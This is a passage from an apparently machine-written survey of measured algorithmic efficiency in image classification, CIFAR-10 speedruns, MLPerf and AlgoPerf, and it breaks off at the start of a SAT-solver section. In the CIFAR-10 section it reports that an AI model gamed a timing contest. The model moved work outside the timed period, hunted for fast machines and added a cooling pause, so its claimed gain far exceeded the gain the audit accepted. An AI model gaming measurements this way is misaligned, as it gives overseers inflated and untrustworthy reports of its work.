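# Measured rates of algorithmic progress in computer vision, SAT solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning

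## What algorithmic efficiency means and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods that computers follow, as distinct from improvement in the computers. If a task took 100 units of computation ten years ago and takes 10 on the same machine today, the method has become ten times as efficient. The rate of improvement is easy to calculate from two such figures. Obtaining figures that allow a fair comparison is much harder, and many disagreements about the pace of algorithmic progress stem from how the figures were obtained.

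Researchers have published estimates for four fields, with efficiency doubling in anything from a few months to several years.

Image classification means assigning a photograph to a category, such as a breed of dog or a type of vehicle. ImageNet is a public collection of labelled photographs, with about 1.28 million in its standard training set. Research groups have used it to compare their classifiers for more than a decade. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on the labelled examples, and this step takes the most computation.

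A SAT (propositional satisfiability) solver decides whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. For example, "(a or b) and (not a)" is true when a is false and b is true, but adding "and (not b)" leaves no choice that works. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible choices, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Engineers nevertheless use SAT solvers on formulas with very large numbers of variables to check chip designs and software.

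Linear programming means finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints. For example, a refinery manager who wants the most profitable mix of products, given limited crude oil and limited hours on each unit, faces a linear program if profit and resource use are proportional to the quantities produced. In the mixed-integer variant, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open, which usually makes the problem far harder.

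In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It chooses actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions, and researchers usually test it on old Atari video games and simulated robots.

### From a gain to a rate

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation or data a method needs to reach a fixed result, and it doubles when the amount needed halves. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applies this convention to image classifiers, so a design that reaches the same benchmark score with half the compute counts as twice as efficient. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations a program performs, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

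If the compute requirement falls by a factor G over T years, efficiency grows by an average factor of G^(1/T) a year and doubles every T/log₂(G) years. In the opening example, G and T are both 10, so efficiency grew by a factor of 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, each year and doubled every 10/log₂(10), or about 3.0, years. Conversely, a doubling time of 16 months gives an annual factor of 2^(12/16), or about 1.68, which is growth of about 68% a year. Some authors instead report the halving time of the compute requirement, which equals the doubling time of efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on large language models, converts annual factors of 4 and 3 into halving times of 6 and about 7½ months.

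Economists often use a continuous growth rate, ln(G)/T, instead. For the opening example, this gives 23% a year, compared with 26% under annual compounding. The gap is larger in faster fields, where a doubling time of 16 months gives 52% under the continuous convention and 68% under annual compounding. Estimates of the returns to research that divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort should therefore use the same convention for both.

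Annual rates calculated over short periods can be absurdly high. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares the language models Grok 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A gain of G = 5 over T = 1/12 years gives an annual factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. But the two models came from different companies, and the difference in compute need not reflect anything researchers discovered in that month.

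A long-run average can hide sudden jumps in efficiency. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, plotted the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They found small fluctuations around an upward drift, plus a large jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural-network methods. A single doubling time for the whole period spreads that jump evenly across all the years, including those with little progress.

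Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, relative to a base year, of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory with 50 times the compute it had ten years ago, and methods that need a tenth as much compute for any given result, has 500 times the effective compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) ask how much more compute it would take to reach today's results by scaling up the old methods, with larger models, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. Cheaper hardware counts toward physical compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same distinction between hardware price-performance (FLOP per dollar) and algorithmic efficiency (performance per FLOP).

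The multiplication is valid only if the gain is the same at every scale, and often it is not. For example, if an old method needs n² operations on a problem of size n and a new one needs 100n, both need the same number at n = 100. The new method needs a hundred times fewer at n = 10,000, but more when n is below 100. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain in training efficiency as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A published figure such as "ten times more efficient" is the value of that function at one chosen scale. A measured gain over an old reference method can thus keep growing merely because developers train larger systems, even if nobody invents anything new.

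### Operations, seconds and samples

Efficiency is always efficiency in some resource, and the four fields do not all count the same one.

Studies of image classification measure training compute. Hernandez and Brown multiply the operations per image by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the training set) and by the number of epochs a network takes to reach the target accuracy. The product does not depend on the machine. Studies of SAT and linear programming solvers mostly measure running time, in seconds on a particular computer, or the number of problems a solver finishes within a time limit. Studies of reinforcement learning count samples, where a sample is one step in which the agent acts and its environment responds. Sample efficiency is one divided by the number of samples an agent needs to reach a given score.

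Measuring running time captures some improvements that counting operations misses. Flash Attention, a technique for organising one part of a language model's computation, shortens running time without changing the number of operations, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. In practice, though, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that savings in operations track savings in running time well, and that other software improvements appear minor by comparison.

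Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, observes that standard benchmarks let researchers easily generate huge amounts of simulated experience, so a higher score may come from more practice rather than better learning. Counting samples helps distinguish the two, which matters because real-world experience is expensive to collect and many real processes are too hard to simulate.

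An algorithm that uses less of one resource can use more of another. An agent that goes over each stored experience many times needs fewer samples but more computation per sample. Hernandez and Brown found that the 2014 network GoogLeNet reached the accuracy of an older network in eleven times fewer epochs, but each epoch took about 2.6 times as many operations, so total compute fell by a factor of 4.3. Savings in training can also make a model more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute but substantially raised running costs.

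Measurements of efficiency sometimes leave out the extra compute a method requires. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This reduces training compute by a factor of more than thirty if one ignores the teacher, but saves nothing if one has to train the teacher first. Distillation also fits poorly with the notion of effective compute, because it reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without allowing the same amount of compute to reach higher ones.

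Changes in the price of a training run cannot isolate the contribution of algorithms. As Hernandez and Brown note, the price also falls when chips improve, cloud providers compete harder or engineers keep their processors busier.

### Three ways to measure

Erdil and colleagues class algorithmic efficiency as a latent variable, which means that analysts cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from other data. Machine learning researchers do this with two methods, the fixed-result comparison and the fitted statistical model. Erdil and colleagues consider neither fully satisfactory, but think either is better than no information. Research on solvers has added a third method, which runs old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

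In a fixed-result comparison, the researcher picks a benchmark and a score that some early system reached, finds how much of the resource later systems needed to reach the same score, and tracks the lowest figure over time. This requires either systems the researcher can run or published records of their training. Dorner used the training curves in each publication to find how many samples an algorithm had needed to reach a set performance level. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, applies the idea to language models. It fits a line through the models that reached a given capability level with less training compute than any earlier model had.

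Researchers can also hold the budget fixed and measure how much the score rises, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. However, equal gains in score can differ in significance. Going from 89% to 94% accuracy and from 94.99% to 99.99% are both gains of five points, but the second is far more impressive because it eliminates nearly all the errors.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the score chosen for the comparison. An old method can reach an easy score with a modest amount of extra compute, so the new method looks only slightly better. For a hard score, the old method might need an enormous amount of compute or never get there, and almost all of the improvement appears algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that choosing a hard score instead of an easy one can change the estimated rate for image classification by a factor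 of about ten.

The series begins with the first system to reach the score, so it also omits the ideas that made that system possible. Hernandez and Brown believe that their method understates progress mainly for this reason. Their figures cover only the final training run. They exclude the compute used for failed attempts and the search for good settings, which an algorithmic advance can increase or decrease.

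Analysts can also fit a statistical model to many systems of different dates, sizes and scores, without choosing a single performance threshold. In the simplest form, performance depends on the sum a·ln(compute) + b·year, with a and b estimated from the data. If b is positive, a later system does better than an earlier one with the same compute, and the analyst attributes the difference to algorithms. One year then improves performance as much as multiplying compute by e^(b/a), so the doubling time is (a/b)·ln 2 years. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.023, the doubling time is 3.0 years, the same as in the opening example.

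Models used in practice have more terms. Erdil and Besiroglu's model has one term for compute and another for the amount of training data, each with its own yearly trend, so it can distinguish algorithms that use compute better from those that use data better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) do the same with model size and data in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of model size and data, so their growth rates add. If effective model size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8.

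Such a model needs a lot of data, ideally well over a hundred systems with known dates, compute and scores, and an equation of roughly the right form. Its yearly trend includes the effects of everything that changes over time but has no separate term in the equation. The model also treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled, which they are not. And since budgets and algorithms have grown together, the fit may attribute gains from one to the other. Epoch AI reports a critique by the researcher Parker Whitfill that problems of this kind could mean progress in language models was up to nine times slower than one such model had suggested.

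Trading machines is an experiment in the plain sense. The researcher runs an old and a new program on an old and a new computer and compares the four results. Invented running times for a single problem, in minutes, show how it works:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 100 | 5 |
| New program | 10 | 0.4 |

The old program runs 20 times faster on the new machine, which is hardware progress. The new program runs 10 times faster than the old one on the old machine, which is algorithmic progress. If the two were independent, the new program would take half a minute on the new machine. It takes less because its developers wrote it for modern processors, so the algorithmic gain on the new machine is 12.5 times. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, acknowledge that hardware and algorithms cannot be fully separated, both for this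 reason and because chip designers respond to the needs of modern algorithms.

Comparing old and new programs is difficult in practice. Old source code disappears, and old binaries may not start under a current operating system. The test problems (called instances) have to be small enough for the old machine but hard enough to show differences between modern programs, which rules out many of the large problems on which a modern solver has its greatest advantage. Fichte and colleagues warn that their conclusions might not hold for other sets of instances.

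Time limits also distort the result. Suppose the limit is 900 seconds, the old solver would have needed 9,000 seconds, and the new one needs 90. Recording 900 seconds for the old solver gives a measured speedup of 10 times, when the true speedup is 100 times. Hernandez and Brown raise this problem about a well-known series of solver benchmarks, where the limit makes the older, weaker versions look faster than they are. Counting the instances each solver finishes within the limit avoids recording a false time. But the count shows only which combination of program and machine solved more, and it can't be converted into a doubling time without running times.

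## Computer vision: the compute needed for a given ImageNet accuracy

The two best-known estimates of algorithmic progress in image classification differ by almost a factor of two. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a model to published results and estimated a halving time of nine months. The nine-month figure has a very wide margin of error, which also affects later estimates of the returns to research effort, because they build on it.

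### Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown used as their fixed target the accuracy of AlexNet, the network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. This was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs. They got this figure from a modern copy of AlexNet. The original paper reported 83.0%, though its test procedure may have been different.

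They then collected 15 later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the training compute each one used through the epoch in which it first matched AlexNet's accuracy. For AlexNet itself, the forward pass, in which the network classifies each image, took 90 epochs × 1.28 million images × 0.77 billion operations per image, or about 8.9 × 10^16 operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the network, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to 2.7 × 10^17. EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion operations per image in the forward pass. Its total for both passes was 6.0 × 10^15 operations, 44 times less than AlexNet's.

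| Network | Year | Epochs to match AlexNet | Operations per image (billions) | Total (10^15) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 368 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 119 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
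| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44 |

The paper's appendix labels these totals as teraflop/s-days, but the arithmetic only works if the unit is 10^15 operations.

The networks saved compute in different ways. ShuffleNet uses very little compute per image but needs 20 or more epochs, while EfficientNet uses more per image but learns much faster. Some influential designs saved little or no compute. To reach AlexNet's accuracy, VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet and ResNet-50 needed a little under half as much as AlexNet, although both reach far higher accuracy with more training.

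A 44-fold reduction over seven years gives a halving time of 15.4 months, which Hernandez and Brown report as 16. One of their tables gives the period as six years, which would make the halving time 13 months. They put the gain from Moore's law (the doubling of transistor counts on chips, here taken to happen every two years) at a factor of 11 over the seven years.

The factor of 44 also depends on some small decisions. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs and gained only 0.3 points in the rest. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if AlexNet's training had stopped at epoch 62, the gain would have been 30 rather than 44, which lengthens the halving time to about 17 months. The learning rate, which controls how much the network adjusts at each step, had a bigger effect. Under the standard settings it dropped sharply after 30 epochs, and many networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch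 31. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden drop with a smooth decline, the measured efficiency of the later networks often rose by a factor of two to four, nearly as much as GoogLeNet's whole advantage over AlexNet. The change made no meaningful difference to final accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown attribute the gains to several ideas. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, cut the compute needed to match an earlier network by a factor of 14 when it was introduced. Two others are residual connections, which let signals skip over layers, and sparse designs, which leave out many of the connections between artificial neurons. Choosing the right network size also helped, since shrinking ResNet-50 to suit the easy target cut the compute by a factor of 2.1. EfficientNet, which was designed using an automated search over possible architectures, was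 1.8 times as efficient as ShuffleNet. Hernandez and Brown tested only some of these ideas by removing them, so the attribution is mostly informed judgement.

The paper also measures progress beyond training on ImageNet. The compute needed to run a classifier with AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 18 in five years, a halving time of 15 months. In machine translation, training compute for a fixed quality fell by a factor of 61 in three years. Training compute fell by a factor of 8 in about a year for the board game Go and by a factor of 5 in two months for the video game Dota, but each of those gains came largely from a single research group improving its own system.

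The paper ends with a more speculative calculation. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and by 2018 ShuffleNet had made image classifiers 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. The calculation assumes that a gain measured on small classifiers also applies to the largest systems of 2018, most of which had nothing to do with images.

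### Why an easy target can mislead

By 2019 few researchers were trying to match AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 passes that level after 8 of its 90 training epochs, and the comparison counts only those 8. Hernandez and Brown point out that only AlexNet's designers had optimised heavily for this target. Better tuning of the later networks could only have increased the measured gain.

A problem in the other direction is that the networks that reach AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute are small and cannot get much more accurate. When Hernandez and Brown trained ShuffleNet v1 to completion, it reached 64.6% top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best guess. Leading classifiers later reached about 87%. A reduction in the compute needed to reach 60% may not carry over to reaching 87%.

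Conversely, a comparison at low accuracy can miss most of the value of designs that work well only at scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2022 experiment in which Andrej Karpathy took a digit-recognition network from 1989 and added modern techniques one at a time. Its error rate fell by more than half with no extra compute or data. But when he tried a miniature vision transformer, a type of network behind many of the best recent classifiers, it performed poorly at the same small scale.

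Hernandez and Brown tested how much the choice of target accuracy mattered by repeating the exercise at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9% top-5. EfficientNet-b1 matched it about four years later with a tenth of the compute. They report a halving time of 17 months and were surprised that it was so close to 16 months. A tenfold reduction over exactly four years would give a halving time of 14 months, so these figures are accurate to within a few months at best. The agreement is reassuring, but it rests on one pair of networks.

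DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford University ran from 2017 to 2020, used almost the same target and measured the cost and time of training. The cost of a training run fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, within a year of the competition's announcement. The number of operations had fallen only tenfold over four years, so better algorithms can explain only a small part of the drop in price.

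Elapsed time is even less informative about algorithms, because adding chips shortens a run without saving compute. NVIDIA reports that fast.ai researchers set a record by training an ImageNet classifier to 93% accuracy in 18 minutes on 128 NVIDIA V100 processors, or about 38 processor-hours. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the final DAWNBench winner took 10 seconds on eight V100s. It was a modified version of a program that took 26 seconds on one V100, so it was 2.6 times as fast but used about three times as much processor time.

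### A model fitted to published classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to published results, so they did not have to choose a target accuracy. They built on an existing collection of 124 ImageNet classifiers and took at most three from any one paper. They left out later re-implementations of old networks, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable, and networks from automated architecture search, which they expected to scale differently.

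The latter rule would exclude EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold gain. The comparison would change little, because the earlier series would then end in 2018 with a 25-fold gain, and its halving time would still be about 15½ months.

Most papers do not report how much compute they used. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore calculated it either from the network's design and the length of training, or from the training time, the number of processors and their peak speed. For the second method, they often had to assume the processors ran at 30% of their peak speed.

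Their equation treats accuracy as the product of two fractions, one limited by compute and the other by data:

σ⁻¹(P) = σ⁻¹(σ(C) × σ(D)) + ε

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

P is top-1 accuracy, and ε is random noise. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and σ⁻¹ reverses it. Compute and data are multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The coefficient α_year measures how much better algorithms use compute each year, and β_year does the same for data. The two fractions are multiplied together, so even a lot of compute cannot make up for a serious shortage of data.

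For AlexNet in 2012, for example, C is 0.889 and D is 1.783. The two fractions are then 0.71 and 0.86, and the predicted accuracy is 61%, close to AlexNet's actual 63% or so. With the same compute and data a year later, C rises by α_year (0.159) and D by β_year (0.019), which raises the predicted accuracy to nearly 64%. Raising C by as much without better algorithms would take about 2.8 times as much compute (e^(0.159/0.154), where 0.154 is α_compute).

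When both fractions are close to one, the equation simplifies to

1 − P ≈ A/compute^α + B/data^β

where A and B shrink as algorithms improve. Researchers had already found that the errors of language models follow a similar scaling law.

The data were too sparse to determine all the coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that pull each coefficient towards zero unless the data support another value. They set the strength of the priors by how well the model predicted classifiers it had not been fitted to. Without the priors, about 5% of the simulated datasets described below gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

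To measure uncertainty, they used the bootstrap. They drew a new dataset of the same size at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and fitted the equation again, repeating this 100 times. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months, which they round to 4 and 25. With only 100 repetitions, each end of the interval depends on the two or three most extreme results, so the ends are uncertain too.

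| Halving time | Annual gain | Gain over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 2 million times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 650 times |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7 times | 38 times |
| 25 months | 1.4 times | 10 times |

The unrounded lower bound of 3.55 months would mean a factor of about 10 a year. Algorithms improved at roughly the pace of Moore's law at the slow end of the range. At the fast end, seven years of research reduced the compute needed by a larger factor than compute grew between AlexNet and the largest training runs of 2018.

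Erdil and Besiroglu also express the annual gain as 101%, with an interval from 25% to 215%. This is a continuous growth rate, so it means growth by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

### How much of the credit belongs to algorithms

Accuracy improved because developers had better algorithms, more compute and more data. It is hard to divide the credit among these because the value of each depends on the others. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and that more compute alone would have raised it to 68% and better algorithms alone to 70%. If we add the compute first, compute gets credit for 8 percentage points and algorithms for 12. If we add the algorithms first, each gets credit for 10.

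The Shapley value, from game theory, resolves this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here compute gets 9 points and algorithms get 11. With three factors there are six orders. Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to the accuracies their equation predicts for pairs of well-known networks.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
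| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarises the results by attributing roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. These figures describe the long comparisons, from AlexNet to the largest networks. Algorithms had a larger share in the early years and a smaller one later, when developers were spending far more on compute. Each factor's share therefore depends on how fast compute budgets grew as well as how fast researchers found improvements. If compute had stayed flat, algorithms would have received nearly all the credit even if they had improved half as fast.

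The same method splits algorithmic progress into ideas that save compute and ideas that save data. Compute-saving ideas explained between 4 and 11 times as much of the improvement as data-saving ideas, but the evidence about data is weak. AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 were all trained on the same number of images, and comparing such networks provides little information about how well a network would do with fewer. The estimated growth in effective data is 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to 134%, so data-saving ideas could have been substantial without showing up clearly in this dataset.

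### Reconciling 16 months with nine

The interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16, so the two estimates are consistent. But Erdil and Besiroglu think the true figure is probably below 16 months, and give two reasons why the earlier method would understate the rate of progress.

The paper's own equation suggests that little of the gap comes from AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, which is the main explanation the paper gives. The equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's level, 7.5 months for 70%, 6.7 for 80% and 5.4 for 84%. The halving time then falls to 0.7 months at 88%. Almost all of this tenfold variation comes from the 88% target, where the equation is close to breaking down. Under the fitted values, a 2012 method trained on AlexNet's images could not have passed about 86% with any amount of compute.

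Their other reason is that improved software libraries may have helped the re-implemented networks, including the new copy of AlexNet. But faster libraries mainly reduce the time each operation takes, and Hernandez and Brown counted operations. Library speed could affect the compute figures that Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time for some published networks, but not the figures they got by counting operations.

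How the networks were trained is probably a more important difference. Hernandez and Brown trained nearly all of theirs with the same basic recipe, making only small adjustments to the learning rate, so their series captures better architectures but leaves out most improvements in training methods. Erdil and Besiroglu used published results from networks trained with each team's own recipe, so their yearly trend includes both. Their dataset also includes large vision transformers, which the earlier study did not cover. Fitting the equation to the retrained networks would settle how much each difference contributes, but neither study did this.

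### Problems with the fitted estimate

The most serious weakness is that compute grew over the same years as algorithms improved. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute of a typical classifier tripled every year. The data would then show how fast accuracy rose, but not how much of the rise came from compute. Only the sum α_year + α_compute × ln 3 in the equation would be well determined, and on the published values it is 0.328. The 95% interval for α_compute runs from 0.075 to 0.229. If we keep the sum fixed, the low value implies a halving time of 2½ months and the high value 25 months. Separating the two effects depends on classifiers that used unusually little or unusually much compute for their date, and there are not many of them.

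Errors in the compute estimates make this worse. Even for AlexNet, the two studies give different figures. Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10^17 operations, while the figure for the retrained copy is 2.7 × 10^17. A discrepancy by a constant factor would not affect the results, because only ratios matter. But random errors tend to push the estimated effect of compute in a regression towards zero, and some of that effect is then attributed to the yearly trend. This would make algorithms appear to improve faster than they did.

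A gradual change in how fully developers used their processors would probably matter less. If utilisation doubled over ten years and the estimates missed it, that would add one spurious doubling to the 13 or so that a nine-month halving time implies.

The dataset has few classifiers for each year, and most are from the later years. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore assumed a constant rate of progress, but warned against concluding that the rate was constant. They also found that the equation often fitted the data about equally well with quite different coefficients. Depending on the version of the model, the estimate jumped to one of these alternatives in 2% to 5% of the simulated datasets.

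The measure of data is also crude. Several of the best classifiers were trained on far more images than the standard ImageNet set contains. The equation includes the number of images but not how varied they are, how accurate their labels are or how closely they resemble the test set. If later datasets were of higher quality, part of the resulting gain in accuracy would be counted as algorithmic progress.

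All the estimates in this section also rely on one benchmark, ImageNet. Researchers worked on it for a decade because progress was visible and rewarded, and Hernandez and Brown chose tasks with those features. They leave open whether tasks that attracted less investment improved as quickly.

### Speed records on CIFAR-10

More recent evidence comes mainly from speed contests and benchmarks. These control some factors much better than the two studies do, but none of those discussed below gives a new halving time for ImageNet.

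CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny colour images in ten categories. The usual contest is to train a network to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) restates earlier records as training times on one A100, a later NVIDIA processor. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about how well AI models do at this contest, gives the most recent times on the same type of processor.

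| Program | A100-seconds to 94% |
|---|---|
| Final DAWNBench winner (2019) | about 32 |
| Page (2019) | about 10.4 |
| tysam-code (2023) | 6.3 |
| Jordan (2024) | 3.29 |
| Later version of Jordan's program | 2.59 |
| Hiverge | 1.98 |
| Claude Fable 5, an AI model (2026) | 1.83 |

Run times should be compared on the same processor because newer hardware alone can shorten them considerably. For *ResNet9*, the cloud company Lambda ran the same CIFAR-10 program on four processors. It took 201 seconds on the slowest and 75 on the fastest, a factor of 2.7.

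From Page's program to the latest record, the time fell by a factor of 5.7 in about seven years, a halving time of nearly three years. Part of this speedup came from engineering. Jordan compiled his program to use the processor more efficiently, which cut the time from 3.83 to 3.29 seconds without changing the mathematics. Algorithmic progress alone was therefore slower than the overall trend.

This is much slower than 9 or 16 months, but the contest started from a program that people had already optimised for speed. The gains look larger over a longer period. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of 2011 reached only 80.5% and used 26 times as many operations as Jordan's. Even ignoring the difference in accuracy, the number of operations needed halved every 33 months. At equal accuracy the reduction would have been far greater, because the last few percentage points take so many operations. Jordan's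 own programs needed 20 times as many operations to reach 96% as to reach 94%.

He also showed how much training methods can contribute when the network stays almost the same. His baseline took 18.3 seconds. Setting the first layer's weights from the statistics of the images, instead of at random, cut this to 8.0 seconds. The time then fell to 3.83 seconds with better starting weights for the other layers, changes to the optimiser and to how the program flips images, and averaging predictions over several views of each test image. If published ImageNet classifiers benefited from comparable improvements, a series that holds the training recipe fixed would miss a good deal of the progress.

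Jordan's tests also cast doubt on the idea that gains multiply. Adding better starting weights to an early version of his program saved 3 of 21 epochs, or 14%. Removing them from the final version raised training from 9.9 epochs to 12.8, so they had been saving 2.9 epochs, or 23%. He found the same pattern for nearly every technique: the number of epochs saved stayed about the same, while the percentage changed. The percentage reported for a new method thus depends on what else is in the program, and multiplying percentages from different papers can give the wrong total.

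AI systems now take part in this contest, and their entries show how easily the timings can now be distorted. Fulcrum asked Claude Fable 5 to speed up the 1.98-second program. The timing software registered an improvement of about 22%, but Fulcrum's audit accepted an improvement of only 7.6%. This came mostly from starting with smaller images and enlarging them during training, a technique familiar from ImageNet contests. Much of the rest came from moving preparation outside the timed period. The model had also searched for unusually fast machines and inserted a 60-second pause to let the processor cool down. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not improve on the 1.98-second program.

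*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a similar attempt at the 96% target, in which AI agents reduced the time from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds (4.6%). Some of the reduction came from skipping checks that the program made only for its log, which legitimately saves time but doesn't improve how the model learns.

### MLPerf and AlgoPerf

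MLPerf is an industry benchmark in which companies report how long they take to train specified models to a target quality. It is a poor source for measuring algorithmic progress in vision. The June 2026 results that NVIDIA published cover language models, an image generator and a recommendation system, but no image classifier. Gains in MLPerf can also come largely from hardware. In the previous round, NVIDIA reported that its newest processors trained a large language model more than four times as fast as the same number of processors from an older generation.

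AlgoPerf, by contrast, holds the hardware fixed. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* because they believed that progress in training algorithms had stalled for lack of a convincing way to compare them. Entrants may change how a network learns, including the optimiser and the order of the data, but not the network itself. AlgoPerf therefore covers the progress in training algorithms that Hernandez and Brown mostly left out, and excludes the architectures that produced most of their 44-fold gain.

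In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report the first competition, which used eight V100 GPUs and eight tasks. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW, a well-tuned version of a standard optimiser. In a separate division, where entrants could not tune their method to each task in advance, the winner was about 8% faster than that division's baseline.

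The two ImageNet tasks gave very different results. On a vision transformer, Distributed Shampoo was about twice as fast as the baseline, reaching the target in 43% of the time allowed rather than 91%. On ResNet-50, only one entry reached the target reliably, and it used 97% of the time. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the ResNet-50 target may have been harder than the others because researchers have spent years finding good settings for that network.

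Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tested 13 entries on four A100s, each using a single configuration for every task. None reached the ResNet-50 target. Four reached the vision transformer target, and NAdamW was the fastest. The overall winner of the competition, a PyTorch version of a newer method, Schedule-Free AdamW, reached neither target. These times cannot be combined with the 2025 times to show a trend, because the organisers had changed the hardware and the time limits and added a ninth task.

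Fixing the hardware does not remove every confounder either. The same version of Schedule-Free AdamW ranked first in its developers' PyTorch implementation but fifth in JAX, another programming framework. Each ResNet-50 training step took more than twice as long in PyTorch, although the two implementations may have processed different numbers of images per step.

The 2026 results also show how much the choice of target matters, since only the target changes. On the vision transformer at full difficulty, NAdamW finished in 75% of the time allowed and the JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW in 88%. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made the target 10% easier, NAdamW took 51% and Schedule-Free AdamW 27%. Schedule-Free AdamW, the newer method, is almost twice as fast at the easier target but slower at the harder one, contrary to the usual expectation that an easy target hides progress.

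## SAT solvers: old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

Nobody measured the usual figure for SAT solvers, a doubling of efficiency every two years. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from an experiment in which Fichte and colleagues counted how many problems old and new solvers could finish on old and new computers. The experiment is fairly good evidence that, on one set of problems, better algorithms helped about as much as better hardware, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much faster either made the solvers.

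### From backtracking to clause learning

SAT solvers usually work on formulas that consist of clauses. Each clause offers several alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Here is a formula with three clauses:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or c)

If a solver guesses that c is false, the second clause forces a to be false and the third forces b to be false, which violates the first clause. So c must be true, and setting a to true as well satisfies the whole formula.

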